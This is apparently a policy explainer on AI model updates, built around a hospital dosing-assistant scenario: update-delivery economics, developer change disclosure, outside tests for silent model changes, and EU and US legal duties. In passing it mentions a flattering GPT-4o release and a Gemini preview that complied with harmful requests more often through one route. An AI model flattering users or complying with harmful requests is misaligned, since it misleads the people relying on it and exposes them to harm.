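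- Automatic delivery saves an operator 59 days of exposure, the gap between the average exposure times of 80 and 21 days estimated earlier for slow and fast delivery.
- On each day of exposure, the fault has a 0.01% chance of causing harm.
- 2% of updates are faulty.
- Operators who wait avoid all the faulty updates.

Let H be the cost of one harm and F the cost of one faulty update to an operator that receives it. The expected saving from automatic delivery is 59 × 0.0001 × H, or 0.0059H. The expected loss is 0.02F. Automatic delivery therefore pays if

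H / F > 0.02 / 0.0059 ≈ 3.4

Automatic delivery is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from a harm is more than about 3.4 times the loss from a faulty update. If a staged rollout stops each faulty update after it has reached 5% of operators, the expected loss falls to 0.001F and the required ratio to about 0.17. Automatic delivery is then worthwhile even if the loss from a faulty update is almost six times the loss from a harm.

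Staging also delays good updates, which reduces the number of days saved. The table shows how that number changes with two such delays, and with an operator that would have installed the fix itself after three days.

| Situation | Days of exposure saved | Automatic delivery pays if H / F is above |
|---|---|---|
| No staging | 59 | 3.4 |
| Staging, no delay | 59 | 0.17 |
| Staging, average delay of a week | 52 | 0.19 |
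| Staging, average delay of 30 days | 29 | 0.34 |
| No staging, operator would have updated after three days | 3 | 67 |

With these numbers, staging updates is worth a considerable delay. The last row shows why a careful operator might object to forced updates. Such an operator gets updates only three days sooner but faces the same risk of a faulty update as everyone else, so automatic delivery is worthwhile only if a harm is 67 times as bad as a faulty update.

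The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the daily chance of harm were 0.1%, the ratio without staging would fall from 3.4 to 0.34. The calculation also treats each operator separately, which understates the harm from faulty automatic updates. When one hospital's assistant fails, its staff can phone another hospital for help, but a bad update may disable both hospitals' assistants at once.

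Some harms should be kept out of this sum and limited separately. Abbas and colleagues also weigh expected costs, but for severe clinical errors they set a maximum acceptable probability instead. Suppose the hospital accepts at most a 0.1% chance that the dosing fault harms a child. At 0.01% a day, the risk reaches that limit after about ten days. The hospital could wait a day or two for the first stage of a rollout, but not 59 days, however much a faulty update might cost.

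## Can operators tell what has changed in a hosted model?

An operator can repeat its dosing tests after an update only if it knows the update happened. To find out whether a hosted model has changed, the operator can read what the developer publishes or test the model from outside. Developers mostly announce launches and retirements. Outside tests can show that a model has changed, but not what changed or why.

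### What developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard scores the public disclosures of nine developers on 29 questions about subjects such as version names, changelogs (published lists of changes) and safety testing. Four further questions apply to seven companies that host models. One person assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one. Nobody else scored the companies independently, so another rater might have given somewhat different scores.

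The developers averaged 44.4% of the maximum score. Cohere scored highest, with 62.9% of the points available to it, just ahead of OpenAI. Meta scored lowest, with 21.6%, perhaps partly because access to its API was restricted during part of the study.

| Practice | Developers that follow it |
|---|---|
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in it | 2 of 9 |
| Offer it in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |
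| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Name the exact version they tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Let outsiders match the served system to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Tie the usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Name the exact version behind their chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The changelogs cover new models and prices in detail, but they cover changes to existing models much less consistently. If a developer tightened its filter on dosing questions, the hospital software company might find nothing about it in the changelog. With most developers, the company would also have to check the page by hand. A developer with a low score may still tell its customers about changes in private emails.

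*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader survey of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and what effects that use has.

### Matching a safety report to the model in use

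Suppose a hospital's safety officer wants to know whether a developer's published test results apply to the model the nurses use. She needs to know exactly which version the developer tested, and she needs a way to confirm that the API runs that version with the same system prompt and classifiers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not say in the card which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to identifying the version it tested. It states that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. The safety officer still has only Anthropic's word that the API runs the same system.

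*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same gap in the public documents of 13 developers and hosts. *The name is not the model* describes a small experiment in which a preview version of Google's Gemini complied with harmful requests far more often through one route than through another, although both routes reported the same version. The experiment shows that such differences can occur, but not how common they are.

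Hosts can also change a model by compressing it. In *The model you audit is not the model you ship*, Ferrara warns that a compressed model can pass short safety tests and still show more bias in long answers. He wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration of each model they test.

The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an operator that recorded the hash during its dosing tests can check later that it is using identical files. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that other companies could do the same. But the hash covers only the files used to compute it, so a developer that filters answers with a separate classifier could replace the classifier without changing the hash.

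### Testing for changes from outside

Chauvin and colleagues' cheap check uses *log probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical requests even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling, so the operator has to compare averages.

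Suppose an operator sends the letter "x" ten times before a suspected update and ten times after it, and three tokens appear as possible first tokens of the reply. For each token, the operator averages the log probability in each period and takes the absolute difference between the two averages.

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 (61%) | −0.60 (55%) | 0.10 |
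| B | −1.50 (22%) | −1.30 (27%) | 0.20 |
| C | −2.00 (14%) | −2.30 (10%) | 0.30 |

The test statistic S is the mean of these differences. With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as the averages for token i before and after,

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here S = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20. To check whether chance could explain a value that large, the operator pools the 20 replies, splits them at random into two new groups of ten and recalculates S, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only four splits give 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the operator can be fairly confident that something changed.

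An operator that tests every hour needs a significance level stricter than 1%. At 1%, it would get about 88 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

The researchers tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They measured accuracy as the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.915 and repeating 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, a difference that could be due to chance. Hourly checks would cost $332 a year with the algebra questions and 14 cents with the new method. The new method was also much better at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of further training.

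They then checked 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the 0.20 in the example would not have counted.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A hospital software company might choose such a model because anyone can inspect the weights, but the company still depends on the host to run those weights unaltered.

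The researchers observed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. At the average rate across all providers, 0.86 changes a year, they would have detected about six. OpenAI's models were therefore probably steadier than most, although smaller changes could have stayed below the detection threshold.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers wrote to four of them about early findings. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

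### A test that needs only the answers

Most services don't reveal log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the text of the replies. It works at temperature zero, where a model picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. But for a few prompts, called *border inputs*, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny fluctuations on the server determine which one the model picks. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then mostly gives one reply.

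An operator would use them as follows:

1. It sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps five that got more than one reply.
2. It sends each of the five 50 times and records how often each reply comes back.
3. At every later check, it sends each of the five three times and compares the replies with the record.

Five prompts work much better than one. If each prompt has two equally likely replies, an unchanged model will give the same reply to one prompt three times in a row a quarter of the time. It will do so for all five prompts less than once in 1,000 checks.

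In tests on nine small models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 on the same scale and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that also needed only the replies reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record showing that on January 29 the host Together AI had begun redirecting requests for a small model from the French developer Mistral to a different, larger one. That match is better evidence than the earlier study had, though it covers only one of the eight changes.

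In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%. They chose mostly cheap models, so the share could differ for the most capable ones. The newest Claude models reject any temperature except the default, so an operator could not run this test on them as designed.

### What the tests miss

Neither method can distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. On one endpoint at the host Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the host had made a superficial change to how the software splits text. A change like that could lead the hospital software company to spend a day repeating its dosing questions.

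The more serious problem is that the tests don't detect changes that affect only prompts they leave out. If a developer adds a classifier that blocks questions about children's doses, or a rule that sends only those questions to another model, the reply to the letter "x" stays the same. Developers can make both changes quickly, so these tests may be least likely to detect the most urgent safety fixes. To detect these two changes, the operator has to keep asking about children's doses.

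Providers can also make monitoring harder, on purpose or not. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on the gateway OpenRouter, which stopped the researchers' one-token requests there. OpenAI did not impose the minimum on its own API.

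Other researchers have instead built tests of whether a provider serves the model it claims to serve. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses for a task with those a trusted copy chooses. This can give strong evidence but not proof, and it doesn't work for a closed model unless the tester has a trusted copy. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that such tests usually compare a service with one reference setup, so an honest provider that changes its settings can look dishonest.

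*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two cases by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. A new system prompt or temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model writes some answers that remain very surprising at any temperature. The test requires running the claimed model locally, so it suits open-weight models. The hospital software company could use it to detect that its host had switched to a cheaper model, but not to check whether an update had corrected the children's doses.

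### Permission to test

Six developers have terms that may deter outside testing. Cohere, which had the best percentage score for disclosure, is the only one of them that mentions benchmarking by name. It forbids customers to use its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes." OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses instead, and a cautious lawyer might advise that this covers published comparisons.

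A developer is unlikely to object if the hospital software company privately repeats its own dosing questions. But the company might hesitate to publish the results, even though other operators of the same model could use them.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbour* that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to be open about their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial aim. The last condition would probably exclude the hospital software company, which has a strong reason to test and is well placed to recognise a wrong dose.

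### Which changes should developers disclose?

Rules that require disclosure of "material" changes leave developers to decide what counts as material. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | When it applies | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation | A retrained model refuses far more medical questions |
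| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation | The model stops giving doses in the format that the operator's program expects |
| Component | The developer changes a classifier, system prompt, routing rule, tool or similar part | Log and disclose the change by a deadline | A new classifier blocks questions about children's doses |

The component trigger would help operators most, because it covers the changes that outside tests tend to miss. The other two triggers require someone to choose the amounts, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Developers could also tune a model to do well on the fixed prompts while its other answers drift. Secret or regularly changed prompts would make that harder.

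The component trigger has no minimum size, so a developer would have to disclose even a small rewording of a system prompt. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that reporting every change would overload users with information they can't use, while reporting nothing would leave them relying on habits they formed with the old version. A doctor who has learned when to trust a system needs to know if an update changes when it can be trusted, but doesn't need to know that engineers retrained it.

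One proposal is to sort a system's measured performance into levels, with a formal response when it crosses from one level to another. In the simplest example given, the top level begins at 90% accuracy, so a fall from 97% to 91% would stay within that level even though the share of wrong answers would triple from 3% to 9%. The proposal therefore includes further thresholds within each level for telling users about changes that matter to them. It sets no general values for these thresholds because the right ones depend on the use.

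A developer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping a complete log but sending alerts selectively. The hospital software company's program could read every entry in the log and start the dosing tests whenever a medical classifier changed. Nurses would hear only about changes that affected their work. Few developers could offer this today, because only two of the nine publish a changelog that software can read.

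### Lighter treatment for minor and safety updates

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, argues for treating some updates more leniently. It draws on a study of 143 changelogs from five developers, published between October 2023 and January 2025. The think tank The Future Society conducted the study and classed 61.1% of updates as able to increase systemic risk, a broad category that includes launching an existing app on another kind of phone. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The sample could not include unannounced updates.

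The article recommends full risk assessments for updates that add abilities or features, and simpler assessments or none for minor improvements. It also recommends that regulators encourage safety updates, presumably because the old danger would remain during a long assessment. That is a good reason not to make the developer wait to fix the dosing fault.

It is a much weaker reason not to tell operators, and the article itself recommends standard public documentation for all model changes. Developers can also be wrong about which updates are minor or safe, as OpenAI was about its flattering version of GPT-4o. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model's answers can't guarantee that it will still behave well after its next update, and cites earlier research in which further training made models lose their resistance to jailbreaks. A developer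 could therefore release an urgent fix after a short assessment, tell operators the same day and finish the longer tests afterwards.

### Notices that attackers can read

A detailed notice can help attackers as well as operators. If a developer describes the prompts that got past its old cybersecurity classifier, attackers can try them on any host that still runs the old classifier, or reword them to get past the new one.

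Operators rarely need that much detail. The hospital software company has to know when the change took effect, which models it covers and what honest users may notice. A notice could read, "On March 3 we changed the medical classifier for all versions of this model. It may decline more questions about children's doses. Please repeat your tests." An attacker would learn little from this. The developer could publish the technical details once every host had installed the fix. It could publish the details of the dosing fault immediately, including the questions that had produced wrong answers, because no attacker is involved.

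Developers could instead notify only their customers. Partnership on AI reports in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it considers no substitute for public information. A private notice can reach the hospital software company as quickly as a public one, but outside researchers could not check the developer's account of the change. A message to thousands of customers would also not stay secret for long, so the developer would still have to leave out anything an attacker could use.

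## What does the law require of developers and operators?

Developers that warn operators about a dangerous fault today usually do so by choice or under a contract. European law will require such warnings for many AI systems, but the main duties do not start until December 2027 or later. The United States has no such general law, although its rules for medical devices and cars already cover repairs made by software.

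| EU law | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Information for firms that build on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
| AI Act | Instructions, corrections and warnings for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act | The same duties for AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
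| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security updates | December 11, 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | December 9, 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them in the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new timetable.

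### Who has to repair the assistant

Under the AI Act, the hospital software company would probably be the *provider* of the medicines assistant, because it sells the system under its own name. The hospital that uses it would be the *deployer*. The AI company would be the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, which carries separate, lighter duties. The duty to correct the assistant would therefore fall first on the software company, even though it can't retrain the model.

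Software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device in the EU, and most such devices need an outside assessment. The assistant would then be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. The requirements could still change, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where equivalent rules for medical devices and other products can replace parts of the Act.

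### Instructions, corrections and warnings

A provider must supply instructions for use with a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover known risks, expected accuracy, human oversight, necessary maintenance (including software updates) and any changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The article doesn't specify a number of days for these steps.

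Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it works. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to believe that normal use may be dangerous must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and must stop using the system without waiting for a fix.

A safety notice could therefore change a hospital's legal position. Once staff have read that the assistant gives toddlers adult doses, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a danger. If it kept using the assistant as before, it would probably breach the Act.

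Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not separately require deployers to install updates. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a hospital would have to install safety updates within a week if the instructions required it. It is less clear whether a deployer must also follow instructions that the provider sends a year after the sale. A careful provider would state in the original instructions that later notices form part of them.

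### Reports to the authorities

When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer learns of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

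The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

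The reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of August 2, 2026, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and it exempts systems already on the market when those rules start unless their design changes significantly.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing data on how they perform, including data from deployers. The Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for the monitoring plan and gave the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead.

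### What the model's developer owes the firms that build on it

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that integrate them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. This includes the acceptable-use policy, the relevant software versions and the technical means of integration. Developers must keep the information up to date, but updating documentation is not the same as warning the companies that rely on it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale.

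A stronger duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The hospital software company could use that agreement to require notice of dangerous faults within 24 hours. The Act does not set a deadline for such notice, so a small company may have to accept whatever a large developer offers.

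The Omnibus added a further duty that applies when a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban could therefore leave a company that ignores it with less safety information.

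### Automatic security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general rule on automatic updates. According to Prighter's *Annex I*, manufacturers must enable automatic security updates by default where suitable. They must also notify users of available updates, offer an easy way to opt out and let users postpone updates temporarily. The encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that manufacturers should separate security updates from feature updates when feasible.

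One of the Act's recitals (the explanations before its binding articles) recommends letting users approve an installation as the last step (Springlex, 2024). It also excludes products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in professional networks and industrial settings where an update could disrupt work. Many corporate AI systems may fit that description.

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends mostly on how the customer gets it.

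| Product | Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A coding agent installed on a programmer's computer | Generally yes, if the company supplies it commercially |
| The hosted model behind that agent | Yes, if the agent's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the agent needs it to work |
| A model that customers reach only through a website or API | Generally no |
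| Free open-source software that its maker does not monetise | Generally no |
| A medical device or a car | No, because separate laws apply |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing's design and the product would lose a function without it. The maker of a free, open-source client library might still be covered if it uses the library to sell access to a paid model.

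Even for covered products, the rule applies only to cybersecurity. It covers a weakness that lets an attacker read patient records, but not a wrong answer to an honest dosing question. The manufacturer must support most products for at least five years. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and tell affected users about it.

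### Who pays when an update is missing or ignored

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective products even if they were not careless. One of its recitals, reprinted in the legal text collection Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. National laws must implement the Directive by December 9, 2026. Products that companies put on the market before then stay under the old rules, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

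The old EU Product Liability Directive judged a product by its condition when the manufacturer released it. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) explains that the new directive also considers the control manufacturers keep after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, that defence fails if the cause was an update, or the lack of one, within the manufacturer's control.

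Product Law Perspective (2026) applies this exception to the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Article 11 of the Directive applies it only to the defence about later defects. The difference may not help a developer much, because under Article 11 the scientific knowledge defence also takes into account knowledge that became available while the manufacturer still controlled the product.

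Prighter's *Recital 31* explains how the Directive connects with the Cyber Resilience Act, which contains the duty to provide security updates. The Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, but it can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by missing security updates.

If the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied, the result depends on when the defect arose and who was hurt.

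| Situation | Likely result under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The product became unsafe after release, and the manufacturer could have installed a fix but didn't | The manufacturer is liable |
| The product became unsafe after release, and its owner didn't install the manufacturer's fix | The manufacturer may escape liability |
| The product was defective from the start, and someone other than the victim ignored the fix | The manufacturer is still liable to the victim |
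| The product was defective from the start, and the victim negligently ignored the fix | A court may reduce or refuse compensation |

The third row applies to the dosing fault if the model gave wrong doses from the day the assistant went on sale. The hospital's neglect would not reduce what the software company owes the injured child, because the child did not refuse an update. The company could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

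Pinning makes it harder to determine who controls an update. If a developer fixes a hosted model but lets the software company stay on the old snapshot, the company has failed to adopt the fix, but the developer could have stopped serving the snapshot. A court might decide that the missing update remained within the developer's control, though no court has ruled on this under the new Directive.

### US rules for medical devices and cars

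In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

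The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will take effect automatically and on all devices.
2. A protocol for data, retraining, testing and delivery, including how the maker will inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The hospital software company could get advance approval to retrain the assistant on new dosing data, provided that the new version passed fixed accuracy tests for each age group. When the company found the fault, it could test and release the correction without waiting for the FDA. A plan covers only changes that the company foresaw, and the company can't use it to give the device a new purpose. Some software that supports doctors isn't a medical device under US law, because the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice.

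If a maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, it generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting the work. Hospitals must tell both the FDA and the maker about deaths that a device may have caused, and must normally tell the maker about serious injuries. Hospitals also have ten working days to make these reports.

Car manufacturers have firmer deadlines for warning users. They must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of identifying it, and notify owners within 60 days of that report. The repair is normally free. A correction sent over the air still counts as a recall, so the manufacturer must send the notices even if it has already installed the fix.

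In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers using its Autopilot system were paying attention, and delivered the repair as a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and that drivers could easily reverse it.

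Federal law does not require private owners to get a recalled car repaired, but a rental company with 35 or more vehicles must stop renting out a recalled car until it is repaired. The company has 24 hours from receiving the notice to comply, or 48 hours if the recall covers more than 5,000 of its cars. The rental rule is a useful precedent for AI operators because it puts the duty on a business that exposes other people to the danger.

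### State laws on AI

Among state laws, Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, comes closest to imposing a duty to warn deployers. It covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about hiring and healthcare. As passed, it required developers to notify the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering that their system had probably caused unlawful discrimination. This duty would not clearly cover an error such as a wrong dose for a child, which can cause harm without discrimination.

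The legislature later postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. It could change the law again, so developers should check the current statute before relying on the date or the 90-day rule.

Two other laws took effect on January 1, 2026, but neither requires developers to warn operators. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An Illinois law requires employers, who are the operators in this case, to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

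### The dosing fault in autumn 2028

Suppose the AI company discovers the dosing fault in October 2028, when all the EU duties above apply. The assistant is a medical device that the software company has recently put on the market, and a child in a European hospital has already fallen seriously ill.

| Who must act | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Tell the software company | As their written agreement provides |
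| Software company | Correct or disable the assistant, and inform hospitals | Immediately for the correction; no fixed number of days for the notice |
| Software company | Report the child's illness to the medical-device authority | Normally within 15 days |
| Hospital | Stop using the assistant if it may be dangerous, and tell the company and the authority | Use stops once the hospital has reason to suspect danger; notice follows without undue delay |

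The report on the child's illness follows medical-device law because Article 73 limits AI Act reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The first row is the weakest point because, if the written agreement sets no deadline, the AI company could spend days discussing the fault internally before telling the company that has to disable the assistant.

If the hospital ignores the warning and another child is hurt, the software company may be liable as the manufacturer of the assistant. The AI company may also be liable, because a defective component is itself a product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims based on contract or fault in place, so the parents could also sue the hospital for negligence. The companies can't use their contracts to limit what they owe the child under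 the Directive, as Product Law Perspective explains, but they can generally agree how to divide the cost between them.

The result would be different for a hiring tool that marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. From December 2027, its provider will have to correct it and inform employers under the same articles. But the Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, and does not compensate people for discrimination alone. A rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law, usually against the employer, so the employer has a strong reason to read the provider's warning.

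Which authority is responsible may also depend on who developed the model and the tool. If the same company develops both the model and the hiring tool, the Omnibus puts the EU's AI Office in charge. If an independent firm builds the tool on another company's model, the national authority remains responsible.

### Where the rules pull apart

The AI Act requires an immediate correction, but a substantial change to a high-risk system also requires a new conformity assessment. Retraining the dosing model might be such a change. The software company can meet both duties by disabling answers about children's doses at once and restoring them after the assessment, although nurses would lose the feature in the meantime. The company could shorten that interruption by including this kind of retraining among the planned changes in its first assessment, much as an American company would with the FDA.

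The conflict is worse when the AI company makes the change. If it replaces the hosted model overnight, the software company may be selling a medical product that nobody has assessed in its new form. Pinning the model version prevents this, but the product then keeps giving wrong doses until the software company has finished its checks. The written agreement could let a blocking filter take effect at once but require approval before a new model is used.

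A quick repair can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could hide the causes, unless it first informs the authorities. Medical-device law has a similar rule. The provider should therefore notify the authority and save the old model, prompts and filters before making the change. A developer that deletes old snapshots on a fixed schedule would have to pause those deletions.

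The exemption for older systems may discourage some repairs. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start can stay outside them as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that redesigned such a system to make it safer would have to meet every requirement, including the assessment, so it might choose a small filter over a thorough repair. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

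A right to refuse an update under one law may not excuse an operator from its duties under another. The Cyber Resilience Act lets an employer switch off automatic security updates for a hiring tool on its own computers. If the tool's instructions require those updates, the employer could still breach the AI Act by using the tool without them.
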